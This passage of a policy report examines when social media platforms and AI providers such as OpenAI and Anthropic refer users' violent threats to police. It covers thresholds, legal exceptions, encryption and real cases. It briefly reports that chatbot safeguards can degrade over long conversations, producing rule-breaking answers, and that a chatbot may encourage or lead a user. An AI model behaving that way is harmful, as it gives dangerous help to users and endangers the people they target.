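A provider's staff also work with much less information than a normal threat assessment team. A team at a school can interview the student, phone his parents, ask teachers what has changed and find out whether there is a gun at home. A provider has the text and some account data, so when it calls a threat credible, it can mean only that the threat is believable as written. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and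 that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns, and OpenAI's reviewers had no obvious way to check whether he had any.

### How well threat assessment predicts violence

The studies of attackers found that many leaked their plans. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies included only people who attacked and so couldn't measure how many others said similar things and did nothing. A reviewer needs that information to assess a worrying conversation.

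*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel et al., 2012) pooled 73 samples covering 24,827 people, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients, whose risk of violence had been rated with structured tools. Of those rated at moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent, while 91% of those rated at low risk did not. The tools were therefore fairly good at identifying people who would not be violent and poor at identifying those who would. A provider's task is harder, because planned attacks are far rarer among chatbot users than violence was in these samples, and the assessors usually had a case history.

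Threat assessment is a better-supported way to handle people who make threats. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools either to adopt Virginia's threat assessment guidelines or to wait. In the schools that adopted the guidelines, students who made threats were more likely to receive counseling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was much too small to show whether the guidelines prevent shootings, which are very rare.

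Many practitioners would accept this, since they see their job as managing a risk over time more than predicting an attack. A school team that is unsure about a student can arrange counseling, talk to him again next week and revise its assessment. A provider can't do most of that, though it can ban the user, direct him to a crisis line or refer him to the police. It can't withdraw a referral once officers are on their way. So providers have adopted practitioners' assessment methods without most of the follow-up that makes an uncertain assessment tolerable.

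### What the provider sends

OpenAI has not made public what it sends to police in a violence case. For child sexual abuse material, it said in a 2025 child safety report that its reports to NCMEC may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. A violence referral presumably includes the worrying messages and whatever the company knows about the user's identity and location, since police could do little without them.

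In one case, there is a dispute over whether the referral also included the chatbot's replies. A farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo spent about two months discussing violence with ChatGPT, including, according to police, a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer argues investigators received only what his client typed. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts in Brazil have stressed the need to analyze the full context of the conversations.

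The chatbot's replies can change the meaning of a user's prompt. "Yes, on Friday, with the rifle" could be a confession or an answer to the question "Does your character go back to the school?" The chatbot might also have asked leading questions or encouraged the user. US law would have allowed OpenAI to include the replies if they related to the emergency. If the lawyer is right, either OpenAI left them out or they were lost on the way from California to Espírito Santo, and a defendant there would have trouble finding out which.

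### Where a referral goes

OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement but does not name the agencies. Press reports describe at least part of a message's route in four cases. The French case is the least certain, and comes from a short news summary, Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. The Anthropic case is the Florida case described above, which *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also covers.

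| Case | Reported route | Missing from the account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, threat to a former girlfriend | OpenAI, then the FBI, then local investigators | When each handover took place | 박 |
| Brazil, threat to a son | OpenAI, then the FBI, then Brazil's Ministry of Justice, then state police | When OpenAI told the FBI | Rijo; InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) |
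| Strasbourg, threat to an intelligence agent | The FBI, then Pharos, France's portal for reporting illegal online content, then French police | How the FBI learned of the conversation | Particle.news |
| Florida, threat to a sheriff's office | Anthropic, then sheriff's deputies | Whether another agency stood between them | Constantin |

According to the French summary, the FBI detected the exchange. It seems more likely that OpenAI referred it to the FBI than that the FBI was monitoring ChatGPT itself, because a referral would match the Brazilian and Florida cases. The summary doesn't establish this, however.

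Using the FBI as a relay means that a provider needs only one contact for the whole country, and the FBI can find the right local force. It also avoids the legal obstacle to sending messages directly to foreign police. But every extra agency takes time and has to understand a file that someone else prepared. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers asked for a more direct route, and O'Leary promised to set up points of contact with Canadian law enforcement so that information would arrive quickly. She did not explain how this would fit with the Act.

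The Brazilian case shows that police may have little time to act once a warning has passed through several organizations. A police official told the BBC, whose report InternetUA reprinted, that the man had apparently planned to kill his son by June 20. The cybercrime unit at the Ministry of Justice passed the information to state police, who arrested him three days later, on June 19, one day before the apparent deadline. It is not known how long the information took to reach state police, so it is impossible to say whether most of that time passed at OpenAI, the FBI or the ministry.

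### When the user's location is unknown

A provider doesn't always know where a user is. O'Leary implies this in her letter by promising to direct people to local helplines "when a user's location is known". No provider has described in detail how it handles a referral when the location is unknown, so the following is an inference from the law and the data that online services usually hold.

The user may have named a town or a school, as the man with the rifle did. If not, the user's IP address usually points to an internet company and a rough area, and a phone number or payment details may identify the user. The provider can give this information to the FBI, which can send an emergency request to the internet or phone company for the subscriber's name and address.

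Each of these clues can mislead. A virtual private network, which routes a user's traffic through another computer, can make someone in Ohio appear to be in Sweden. A billing address may be out of date, or it may belong to a parent who pays for the account. If the provider sends the case to the wrong local force, officers there may take hours to find out that the school is not in their area. Sending the case to a national agency is therefore sensible when the location is uncertain, even though it adds a step.

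### What police do with it

Police who receive a referral have to establish that it is genuine, who wrote the messages and whether that person could carry out the threat. A sensible officer would call the provider back on a number she already had, in case the caller had falsely claimed to work there. She would then look for previous police calls to the address, a criminal record and any sign of firearms. These are ordinary police methods, but public accounts of the known cases mostly begin when officers reach the door, after these checks would have taken place.

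In a less urgent case, officers might visit and ask the person what he meant. They can do this without a warrant because he is free to refuse to talk. To search his home, US police generally need a warrant, his consent or an emergency that makes waiting unreasonable. A referral can help justify any of these steps, but it doesn't give police a special power to enter.

The known searches produced mixed results. In Brazil, InternetUA reports, officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. The police official said that everything the platform had reported was true. The man denies meaning to harm his son, and a noose is more consistent with a danger to himself than with a plan to attack other people. In Strasbourg, according to Particle.news, police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because the man had only asked an AI questions.

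Police can also treat the case as a medical one. The Strasbourg prosecutor said the man had a history of psychiatric problems, and he was hospitalized against his will. US state laws generally let police take someone for a short involuntary examination if he seems dangerous because of a mental illness. More than twenty states, including Florida, also let a judge temporarily remove guns from a person who appears likely to hurt himself or others. For the man with the rifle, such an order might be more useful than an arrest, since it would remove the weapon even if prosecutors couldn't show that his messages were a crime.

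The provider may never learn what the police found. OpenAI says it revises its review processes and escalation criteria in response to observed usage, emerging risks and advice from experts, but it doesn't mention the results of police inquiries. Unless police report back, a reviewer who referred a harmless novelist has no reason to judge similar cases differently.

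## When do social media and messaging platforms report a threat to police?

Meta, Discord, Snap and TikTok have each published criteria for when they involve the police, usually in a sentence or two within longer rules about what users may post. YouTube, Reddit, X and Roblox set their own criteria, which may differ from these.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sets out its test for reporting a threat to police in *Violence and Incitement*. The chat service Discord words its test differently in its transparency report for March 2025 to March 2026 (Discord, 2026) and in an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley (Discord, 2026). Snap's *Threats, Violence, & Harm*, updated in September 2026, gives the test for Snapchat.

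TikTok's wording comes from its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which its US company filed with California's attorney general in April. The wording may have changed since then. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to company rules, recorded a notice that new TikTok guidelines would replace the old ones on September 24.

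| Company | Stated test | Does it promise to report? | Suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "genuine risk of physical harm or direct threats to public safety" | It says it will "work with law enforcement" | Not addressed in the violence policy |
| Discord, transparency report | "credible threat of death or serious bodily injury" | No, it "may" disclose | Not mentioned with the test |
| Discord, letter | "imminent risk of serious physical injury or death" | No, it "may" disclose | Included |
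| Snap | "credible and imminent threat to human life or safety" | No, staff "may" alert police | Staff send resources and may alert emergency responders |
| TikTok | "specific, credible, and imminent threat to human life or serious physical injury" | Yes, it says "we report" | Under its 2024 rules, it "may" contact emergency services |

### What the tests depend on

All four companies consider how serious the harm would be. Discord and TikTok use roughly the same threshold as the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, which is a danger of death or serious injury. Meta's wording is broader and covers a genuine risk of physical harm. A believable threat to punch a classmate would meet Meta's threshold, but it probably wouldn't justify giving police a private message under the exception.

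Meta has more freedom with public posts, which police can also read themselves. In a 2018 case involving Facebook, the California Supreme Court held that people who post publicly consent to disclosure under the Act, so a provider can pass on a public post without an emergency.

Snap's documents differ on how serious a threat must be for Snap to refer user data to police. The *Community Guidelines* mention only threats to human life, while *Severe Harm* also includes threats to "safety, or well-being", which would cover a threat to break someone's arm.

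Snap and TikTok also require the threat to be imminent, but neither defines that in hours or days. Meta's test doesn't require imminence. Discord requires it in its letter, but the test in its transparency report is whether police must know about the threat to avert the harm. This is closer to the legal test, which is whether disclosure can wait rather than whether the attack is near.

The companies judge credibility differently. Meta tries to separate casual remarks from real threats by looking at language and context, and may consider a person's public visibility and the risks to their physical safety. It presumes that some threats, such as a wish that someone would kill terrorists, are not credible unless it has specific evidence otherwise. Snap warns users not to joke about life-threatening harm, because it may treat a "joke" as credible and escalate it to police.

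A company can also require details before it believes a threat. In early 2024, the FBI made emergency requests to Automattic, which owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, for data about two users. One had threatened to kill Zionists. Automattic refused because the threat was general and hyperbolic, with no specific target, date, time, location or means. The other had idolized the Columbine school shooters and expressed a possible desire to commit a school shooting. Automattic refused again, citing insufficient evidence of "immediate danger", although in 2002 Congress had removed the word "immediate" from the legal test for disclosing messages.

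These were police requests, so they don't show what Automattic would report on its own initiative. But a company that won't release data when the FBI asks is unlikely to volunteer it on the same evidence. OpenAI's more flexible criteria don't require such details.

None of the four companies promises to report every apparent crime. Snap comes closest, since its rules on severe harm say it refers conduct such as drug sales and sexual exploitation to the authorities "in some instances". TikTok forwards suspected drug activity only when it poses a specific, credible and imminent threat, the same test it uses for violence.

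### How one post could lead to different decisions

Suppose a student writes this to a 40-member group in June: "First day back in September I'm shooting Mr. Hale. My uncle's pistol is already in my room."

The post names a victim, a weapon and a day, so a TikTok reviewer would probably find it specific and credible. But September is more than two months away, so a reviewer who takes "imminent" literally would remove the post and ban the student without calling the police. A Discord reviewer using the transparency report's wording could refer the same post, because it is a credible threat of death and police can't prevent the shooting if they don't know about it. Under the wording in Discord's letter, the delay would again count against a referral.

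A different TikTok reviewer might argue that the threat is imminent because the student already has the pistol and could change his mind about the date. I think this is the better reading, but it makes "imminent" mean little more than "serious". The companies' published wording doesn't make clear which reading their staff use.

Now suppose the student had written, "Blowing up the gym tomorrow if we have to run laps again lol." Snap might refer this post because it threatens a school on a specific day, and Snap tells users that it may penalize their accounts for such threats regardless of intent. A Meta reviewer who considers the context could easily decide that the student is complaining about gym class. Meta might therefore refer only the first post and Snap only the second, so ranking the companies from strict to lenient would be misleading.

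A reviewer can't hear a student's tone of voice, so Snap's approach of treating some jokes as threats should catch a few attackers who hide behind humor, but it should also send police to the homes of more teenagers who were only joking. Snap does allow users on its platform to share someone else's threat to warn others or get help, which matters because frightened students often pass around screenshots of a threat.

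### Removal is a lower bar than referral

A platform may remove a threat without judging it credible. Meta removes even non-credible threats of serious injury against most people, and requires credibility mainly when the target is a public figure or a group not defined by a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The removal of a post therefore doesn't prove that Meta considered the threat credible and failed to report it to police.

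Meta has a more elaborate procedure for veiled threats, where the writer doesn't say what he will do. Reviewers need one sign of a threat in the words and another in the context. The words could refer to a past massacre, or hint that the writer knows the target's home address or route to work. The contextual sign could be a complaint from the target, a judgment by local experts that the statement could lead to imminent violence, or the fact that the target is a child. "I know which bus you take" might qualify if the target reports it. Meta has published this procedure for removing posts, but its test for involving police is much less detailed.

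### Promises and discretion

TikTok makes the firmest commitment of the four, since it says it reports threats that meet its test. However, TikTok's own staff decide whether a threat is specific, credible and imminent, so they have nearly as much discretion as Snap and Discord, which say they "may" report threats. Meta's phrase "work with law enforcement" is vaguer still, because it could mean a referral, an answer to a police request, or both.

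TikTok has been less firm about suicide than about threats to others. Under its older guidelines, it said it would report violent threats that met the three-part test, but only that it "may" contact local emergency services about someone who shared details of a plan to harm themselves (TikTok, 2024). The difference makes sense if a crisis line or a friend can sometimes help more than a police officer.

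Snap also treats the two risks differently. Its staff usually send a suicidal user a list of resources, and they can notify emergency services if needed. Snap sent these resources 38,503 times in the second half of 2025. Discord mentions self-harm in its letter when discussing users who appear in a child-abuse report but have done nothing reportable themselves. It doesn't send these users' account data to NCMEC, but it may give the data directly to police if a user seems to be in immediate danger, such as a child who is being blackmailed and talks about suicide.

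Meta's violence policy covers harm to others. Facebook has handled suicide separately since at least 2017, when Rosen described how its reviewers alerted local authorities.

### How many referrals the platforms make

Discord made 178 "proactive disclosures" to law enforcement between March 2025 and March 2026, excluding its reports to NCMEC. That is about one every two days, on a service that more than 90 million people use daily. Over the same period, it disabled 16,288 accounts for harassment and bullying, a category that includes threats to harm others. That is about 90 accounts for each disclosure, but many of those users had presumably harassed someone without threatening violence.

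Discord also doesn't say how many of the disclosures involved violence and how many involved suicide, how many went to foreign police, what police found, or whether its figure counts two disclosures about the same user as one or two.

Police sent Discord almost ten emergency requests for every disclosure it volunteered. At OpenAI, by contrast, referrals to police seem to outnumber emergency requests. One likely reason is that Discord users, unlike most chatbot users, write messages that other people can read. Some of those people call the police, who then ask Discord for the user's data.

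Snap says in *Government Requests and Intellectual Property Takedown Notices* that it works to "proactively escalate" possible threats to life. Like Discord, it publishes detailed figures on police requests, including subpoenas, warrants and emergency requests, but it gives no figure for its own referrals. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 197,967 enforcement actions for threats and violence in the second half of 2025, with a median time of one minute from detection to final action. That is too short for a real threat assessment, so referrals presumably take a slower route.

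Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* measures how prevalent violent content is on its platforms, not how often the company contacts police. TikTok says it reports threats, but its statement doesn't include how many.

### What end-to-end encryption changes

Even platforms that can read messages depend heavily on users to report threats. Of Snap's enforcement actions for threats and violence, 78% followed a user's report and 22% followed automated detection. For drugs, the proportions were nearly reversed. This may be because dealers advertise where strangers can see them, while threats often appear in conversations between people who know each other.

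Snap's automated tools focus on public areas of Snapchat, and the app deletes messages by default. If a recipient reports a message in the app, Snap can review and keep it. California schools and some mental health professionals also have a dedicated channel for reporting to Snap, so a principal who hears about a threat can report it without waiting for a student to do so.

End-to-end encryption makes a provider almost completely dependent on such reports. The sender's device scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, which means the provider can't read it. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt personal messages this way, and Meta began making it the default for personal chats on Messenger in 2023. Discord introduced end-to-end encryption for voice and video calls in 2024, but not for text messages.

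If the student sends his threat against Mr. Hale to a friend on WhatsApp, classifiers on Meta's servers can't flag it and reviewers can't come across it. If the friend does nothing, Meta makes no referral because it never detected the threat.

If the friend reports the student, WhatsApp receives up to the last five messages he sent her, in readable form. Reviewers can then apply the same test as for an ordinary post, but with less context. The five messages might include the threat but not the earlier message in which the two friends agreed to write a crime story.

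The provider also has to consider whether the person reporting a threat invented it. Facebook developed a technique called message franking to check this in Messenger's encrypted chats. The sender's app attaches a code computed from the text and a secret key, and Facebook's server stamps the code without being able to read the message. If the recipient reports the message, their app sends Facebook the text and the key, and Facebook checks that they produce the stamped code. This proves that the account sent those words, but not that the account's owner did.

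A provider could avoid relying on reports by scanning messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Apple announced a similar system for known child-abuse images in 2021 and abandoned it the next year, after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material. Scanning for threats would be harder, because software would have to interpret new sentences instead of matching known images.

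Providers of encrypted services can usually still see some account data, such as a phone number, IP addresses and when someone used the service. WhatsApp can also see profile photos and group names. A group called "Kill Mr. Hale" might justify a closer look, but most account data doesn't show what a person intends.

Account data is more useful once someone else has reported the threat. If the friend shows the student's message to police, they may only need help finding him. WhatsApp can give them his phone number and recent IP addresses under the emergency exception for account records. Signal could provide much less, because it keeps little more than the phone number and the dates the account was created and last connected.

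## When do AI providers report a conversation to police?

OpenAI has published its test for reporting a conversation to police and has loosened that test since 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Character.AI have mostly reserved a broad right to share conversations without saying when they will use it.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI described its policy on threats to others in one paragraph of *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), a post mainly about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to the post, when OpenAI detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement".

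O'Leary described the earlier test a little differently in her February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that OpenAI had not told police when it banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", and that it had since changed its criteria. OpenAI described the new test most fully in its April 2026 post on community safety.

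| Source | What staff look for | Must the user discuss target, means and timing? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, on June 2025 | "credible and imminent planning" | Not stated | A referral, if the case met the threshold |
| Post, August 2025 | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | Not stated | OpenAI "may refer" the case |
| Letter, on the new criteria | "imminent and credible risk" | No | The case merits a referral |
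| Post, April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | No | "we notify law enforcement" |

The clearest change is that staff can now refer a user who hasn't discussed a target, a means or a time, if they still judge the risk to be imminent and credible. The two posts alone may not show this change, because the August 2025 post never said that users had to mention those details. But O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" to allow for users who leave them out.

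OpenAI also now looks for risk, whereas the letter says it used to look for planning. A person can be dangerous before he has a plan. For example, if a user has just lost his job, bought a gun and begun to write admiringly about a man who shot his colleagues, a reviewer would see several signs of risk but might find no planning.

Every version requires the danger to be imminent, but that requirement is looser than it used to be. For users who leave out details such as the date, O'Leary's phrase is "potential risk of imminent violence". Read literally, this requires only that violence might happen soon, which is true of almost any user who worries a reviewer. OpenAI presumably doesn't apply the phrase so literally, but it hasn't said what counts as imminent.

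The change from "may refer" to "we notify" makes the commitment firmer only once staff have decided that a case meets the test, and the test now leaves more to their judgment. The April post also drops the words "serious physical" before "harm". This is probably not a real change, because the same post reserves in-depth investigation for signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm".

The best evidence that the threshold changed is O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered it today. But she wrote this after the attack, when the warning signs were bound to look stronger than they had to the original reviewers.

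One account also doesn't show how many others would now meet the threshold for referral, and OpenAI has published no earlier referral figures for comparison. It has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, and Rijo reports that these will include anonymized examples of violence-related harm. A few examples from either side of the threshold would help outsiders understand it better than another definition would, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it will include any.

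### Why OpenAI did not refer suicidal users

In the August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was not currently referring self-harm cases to police because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". US law did not require OpenAI to withhold these cases, and Facebook was already referring such cases to police by 2017.

OpenAI's policy has a reasonable defense. Armed officers can frighten or humiliate someone in crisis, and in the United States police have shot some of the people they came to help. People might also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they thought doing so could bring police to their door. But a user who has overdosed and is typing a goodbye needs an ambulance within minutes. A hotline number won't help him if he doesn't call it, and perhaps nobody else knows what he has done.

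In many of these cases, OpenAI prefers to involve people the user knows. By April 2026 it could notify parents with linked accounts if its systems and reviewers detected signs of acute distress in a teenager, and it was preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Teenagers may be an exception to the rule about police. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. The news article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* also mentions possible contact with police in describing the parental controls.

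OpenAI applies a wider test when police contact it first. Its policy on government requests covers emergencies that endanger "a person", and that person can be the user. For example, if a mother phones the police because she fears her adult son is about to kill himself, and they ask OpenAI for his data, the company can give it to them. The August 2025 rule would have kept OpenAI from reporting the same messages to police on its own initiative.

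A user who plans to kill his family and then himself was never covered by that rule, because he is a danger to others.

### What other AI providers say

Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the policy's main disclosure clause. Anthropic may share personal data with the authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. It may also do so to comply with the law, to deal with fraud or other illegal activity, or to enforce its terms and protect safety.

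The post's title overstates the change by presenting it as good faith replacing a warrant. The earlier version, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, already listed "safety" and the "rights of others" among the reasons for disclosure. US law has also allowed providers to disclose messages voluntarily in an emergency, without a warrant, since 2001.

The critics have a better point about the clause's breadth, because it covers serious harm to property and the emergency exception does not. If the Stored Communications Act applies to Claude, Anthropic's privacy policy can't override the Act to let the company report a plan to wreck an empty shop. Anthropic might argue that users consented to such disclosures when they accepted the policy, but a court could easily doubt that clicking "agree" is enough.

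Anthropic normally requires valid legal process before it gives information to a government. It makes an exception when the information might avert an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death." This rule covers requests from police, but it sets no standard for what Anthropic's staff must find before they call the police themselves.

Anthropic makes a firmer promise about child sexual exploitation, where Congress already requires reports. In the usage policy passage that ConductAtlas quotes, the company says it "will report" child sexual abuse material, and attempts to coerce or entice minors into sexual activity, to the authorities. For policy breaches in general, it keeps its discretion, saying only that it "may throttle, suspend, or terminate" a user's access, according to ConductAtlas.

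In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for its police referrals and that its policies don't specify who decides or how quickly. Anthropic's two known referrals don't reveal the threshold, because almost any threshold would cover messages this explicit if staff took them seriously. In August 2026, one user said that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The other, a Florida woman, told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. She was charged with a felony (Wilkins 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

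In the August case, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. If the man with the rifle wrote to Claude on a Monday afternoon and Anthropic took equally long, police would hear about him on Friday morning, the day of his planned attack. The weekend may explain some of the delay, and it isn't known when a reviewer first read the messages.

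Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The total doesn't show how often Anthropic sees threats, because it covers many kinds of violation, including use of Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

Meta's general privacy terms give it similar discretion. ConductAtlas quotes the terms, under which Meta "may access, preserve, and share information" with law enforcement to protect people, address illegal activity or prevent death. Meta goes further in its policy on violence, where it promises to work with law enforcement, but that policy mainly covers what people post for others to see, and it isn't clear whether the promise extends to a private conversation with Meta AI.

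Google and Microsoft have used wording closer to the emergency exception. Google has said it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent death or serious physical harm. Microsoft's privacy statement has long allowed disclosure to help prevent loss of life or serious injury. xAI and Character.AI have relied on looser clauses about protecting people's rights, property or safety. All of these clauses only permit disclosure. Users of Gemini, Copilot, Grok or Character.AI can learn from them that a referral is possible, but not how hard the company looks for threats or what evidence would persuade its staff to make a referral.

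Human reviewers at an AI company may read conversations for reasons other than finding threats. Google has told Gemini users that reviewers read some conversations to improve the product, and that it separates these conversations from users' accounts first. A reviewer who came across a threat might therefore not know who wrote it.

*AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno, looks at this gap between published rules and actual practice. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it in November 2026. The paper examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say publicly about violent content. Brinsa treats it as an attempt to trace the steps between a violent conversation and a report to police. Public documents can show which of those steps a company has described, but not what its staff do about the rest.

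*Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (Moreno and Aaronson, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by reviewing the companies' websites and technical papers and by testing the chatbots. It found significant gaps between what the companies said and what they did. The study covered responsible AI principles in general, so it is a reason to be wary of published policies but not evidence about police referrals.

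### Three conversations

Three invented conversations show where OpenAI's change of wording matters.

The first comes from the man with the rifle, who has named a school and a day.

In the second, a user spends six weeks describing shootings to ChatGPT. He works out where the gunman stands, which way the crowd runs and how long the police take to arrive, and he asks ChatGPT to correct anything unrealistic. He sometimes says the scenes are for a novel. He never names a real place, gives a date or says that he owns a gun.

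In the third, a user types "I'm going to kill my boss" because she refused him a day off. He then asks for help writing her a polite email.

| Conversation | OpenAI's August 2025 wording | OpenAI's April 2026 wording | US emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, rifle and Friday | Meets the test, and OpenAI "may" refer | Meets the test, and OpenAI notifies police | Permits a referral |
| Six weeks of shooting scenes | Probably fails | **The text does not settle it** | **The text does not settle it** |
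| Outburst about a boss | Probably fails | Fails | Does not permit a referral unless staff believe the threat |

If staff believe the man, as assumed in the first row, the tests give the same result. The only difference is how firmly OpenAI commits to acting.

The third user makes the bluntest threat of the three, and the August 2025 wording handles it less well than the later wording. "Imminent threat of serious physical harm" doesn't include the word "credible", so a very literal reviewer could say that the outburst qualifies. In practice, the email shows that the user is only venting. It also matters legally, because staff who think he is venting can't rely on the emergency exception. If he had typed the threat and then logged off, the case would be harder to judge under all three tests.

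OpenAI's new wording was presumably meant to cover the second conversation. Under the August 2025 wording, a reviewer had good reasons not to report it to police, since the user threatens nobody and nothing suggests when he might act. The April 2026 wording removes the most obvious objection, that he has named no target or date, but the reviewer still has to find something that makes the risk imminent and credible. Six weeks of this conversation and a request for realism could come from someone planning violence or from someone writing a novel.

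The emergency exception doesn't settle the matter either. It doesn't list required details, so a provider may report a user if it reasonably believes he is about to attack someone, but a reviewer's unease isn't enough. One more message could decide the matter, because the same six weeks would look like preparation if the user asked which doors stay unlocked at a shopping mall in his town, or wrote that he had picked up the gun that morning.

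A mistaken report would also reveal more about this user than about the other two. A provider could argue that all six weeks of messages relate to the emergency, and police might then receive his entire unfinished novel and whatever he told ChatGPT about himself while writing it.

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes a report that proposes referring serious threats to police, after human review, if they are credible, specific and imminent. Providers would use their own discretion over material that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and 988, the US crisis hotline, could offer support in some cases. Violent scenes with no real target aren't specific, so the provider would probably deal with the user itself. Many novelists would avoid referral this way, but so would someone planning an attack who was careful never to name the building. O'Leary's letter suggests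 that OpenAI changed its criteria with such planners in mind.

### How a conversation with a chatbot differs from a public post

The case for referring a chatbot user to police depends almost entirely on a prediction about what the user will do next, because nobody else has read the threat and been frightened by it. A public threat does harm even if its author never acts. The person named may be afraid to go to work, or a school may close for the day, so a platform that removes the post and calls the police is responding partly to harm that has already happened. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, an AI system may encounter signs of planning before anyone has made a public threat and before the conduct is clearly illegal. Police have the best chance of preventing an attack at that stage, but the evidence is also at its weakest.

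The lack of an audience also makes it harder to judge whether a chatbot user is sincere. People who post threats are often showing off. A chatbot user has no followers to impress, so he may mean what he types, or he may be saying something outrageous just to see how the chatbot will answer, as many people do.

Fiction causes more trouble than it does on social media because the chatbot takes part in it. In a role-play, "I load the rifle and walk toward the gate" is an ordinary move in a game, and the chatbot may have asked for it by describing the gate. The agreement to play may be several hundred messages back. A reviewer who starts at the flagged line sees a man with a gun, and one who starts at the beginning sees two characters in a war story. (The reviewer who starts at the beginning also needs a free afternoon.)

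People tell chatbots things they would never post publicly. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that people bring ChatGPT deeply personal decisions and ask it for advice, coaching and support. Some of these users have obsessive-compulsive disorder, which often causes unwanted thoughts of hurting someone. These thoughts horrify the people who have them and aren't a sign that they want to act on them. A man who writes that he can't stop picturing himself stabbing his wife may be describing a symptom, and a report to police could do him serious harm. Staff with clinical training are more likely to recognize such symptoms, which is one good argument for OpenAI's use of mental health experts in difficult cases.

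OpenAI said it does not refer self-harm cases to police because these conversations are private. A confession of violent thoughts is just as private, but someone else could be killed, and that person has no say in whether the user gets help. That seems a good enough reason to treat the two differently when the danger is real. It is a weak reason when a reviewer is guessing, because the user then loses privacy over a danger that may not exist.

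OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. If something similar happens with violence, a user who spends weeks on shooting scenes could get more practical help near the end than at the start. OpenAI has since worked on the problem but still describes recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

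### Chatbots that the provider cannot read

Some AI services are built so that the provider can't see the conversation. Meta introduced such a mode on WhatsApp in May 2026. Such a service is harder to build than ordinary encrypted messaging because a chatbot has to read a message to answer it, and the chatbot normally runs on the provider's computers.

The usual solution is to run the model inside a sealed section of a processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts that section's memory, so even the people who operate the machine can't read it. Before the user's phone sends anything, it checks a cryptographic proof that the sealed section is running the software the company promised. The phone then encrypts the message so that only this software can read it. Apple described a similar system in 2024, and Meta described one for WhatsApp, called Private Processing,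 in 2025.

If the man with the rifle used such a service, the chatbot could refuse to help him and suggest a hotline, but no reviewer would see what he had written. A friend couldn't report him either, as she could in an ordinary WhatsApp chat, because the only other participant is software. The emergency exception wouldn't apply, because it requires the company to believe there is an emergency, and the company wouldn't know about this one.

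A provider could put a classifier inside the sealed section to alert its reviewers. If the alert included the messages, the provider would be able to read some conversations and would have to stop telling users that it couldn't. With only a score, reviewers would have no way to check whether the classifier was right, and calling the police would leave the decision to software, which OpenAI and Anthropic both avoid.

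Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss company Proton launched in 2025, encrypts saved conversations so that Proton can't open them later, but its servers have to process each message in readable form to produce a reply. Such a service could in principle check messages for threats as they arrive, though its staff couldn't go back through a user's history. Anyone with a good enough computer can also download a model such as Meta's Llama and run it at home, in which case no provider holds the conversation.

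These alternatives limit what a lower reporting threshold can achieve. A man who is planning an attack and has read about ChatGPT users being arrested can switch to a service that nobody monitors, and so can a novelist who doesn't want strangers to read his drafts. The angry employee probably won't switch, because it hasn't occurred to him that anyone might take him seriously.

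## When have providers seen warning signs and police were not told or did not act?

In June 2025, staff at OpenAI read a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, banned the account and decided not to contact police. On February 10, 2026, the same user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. OpenAI admits the central facts, so this is the best-documented missed threat at an AI provider. Most details of what the staff read and how they reached their decision are still secret or disputed.

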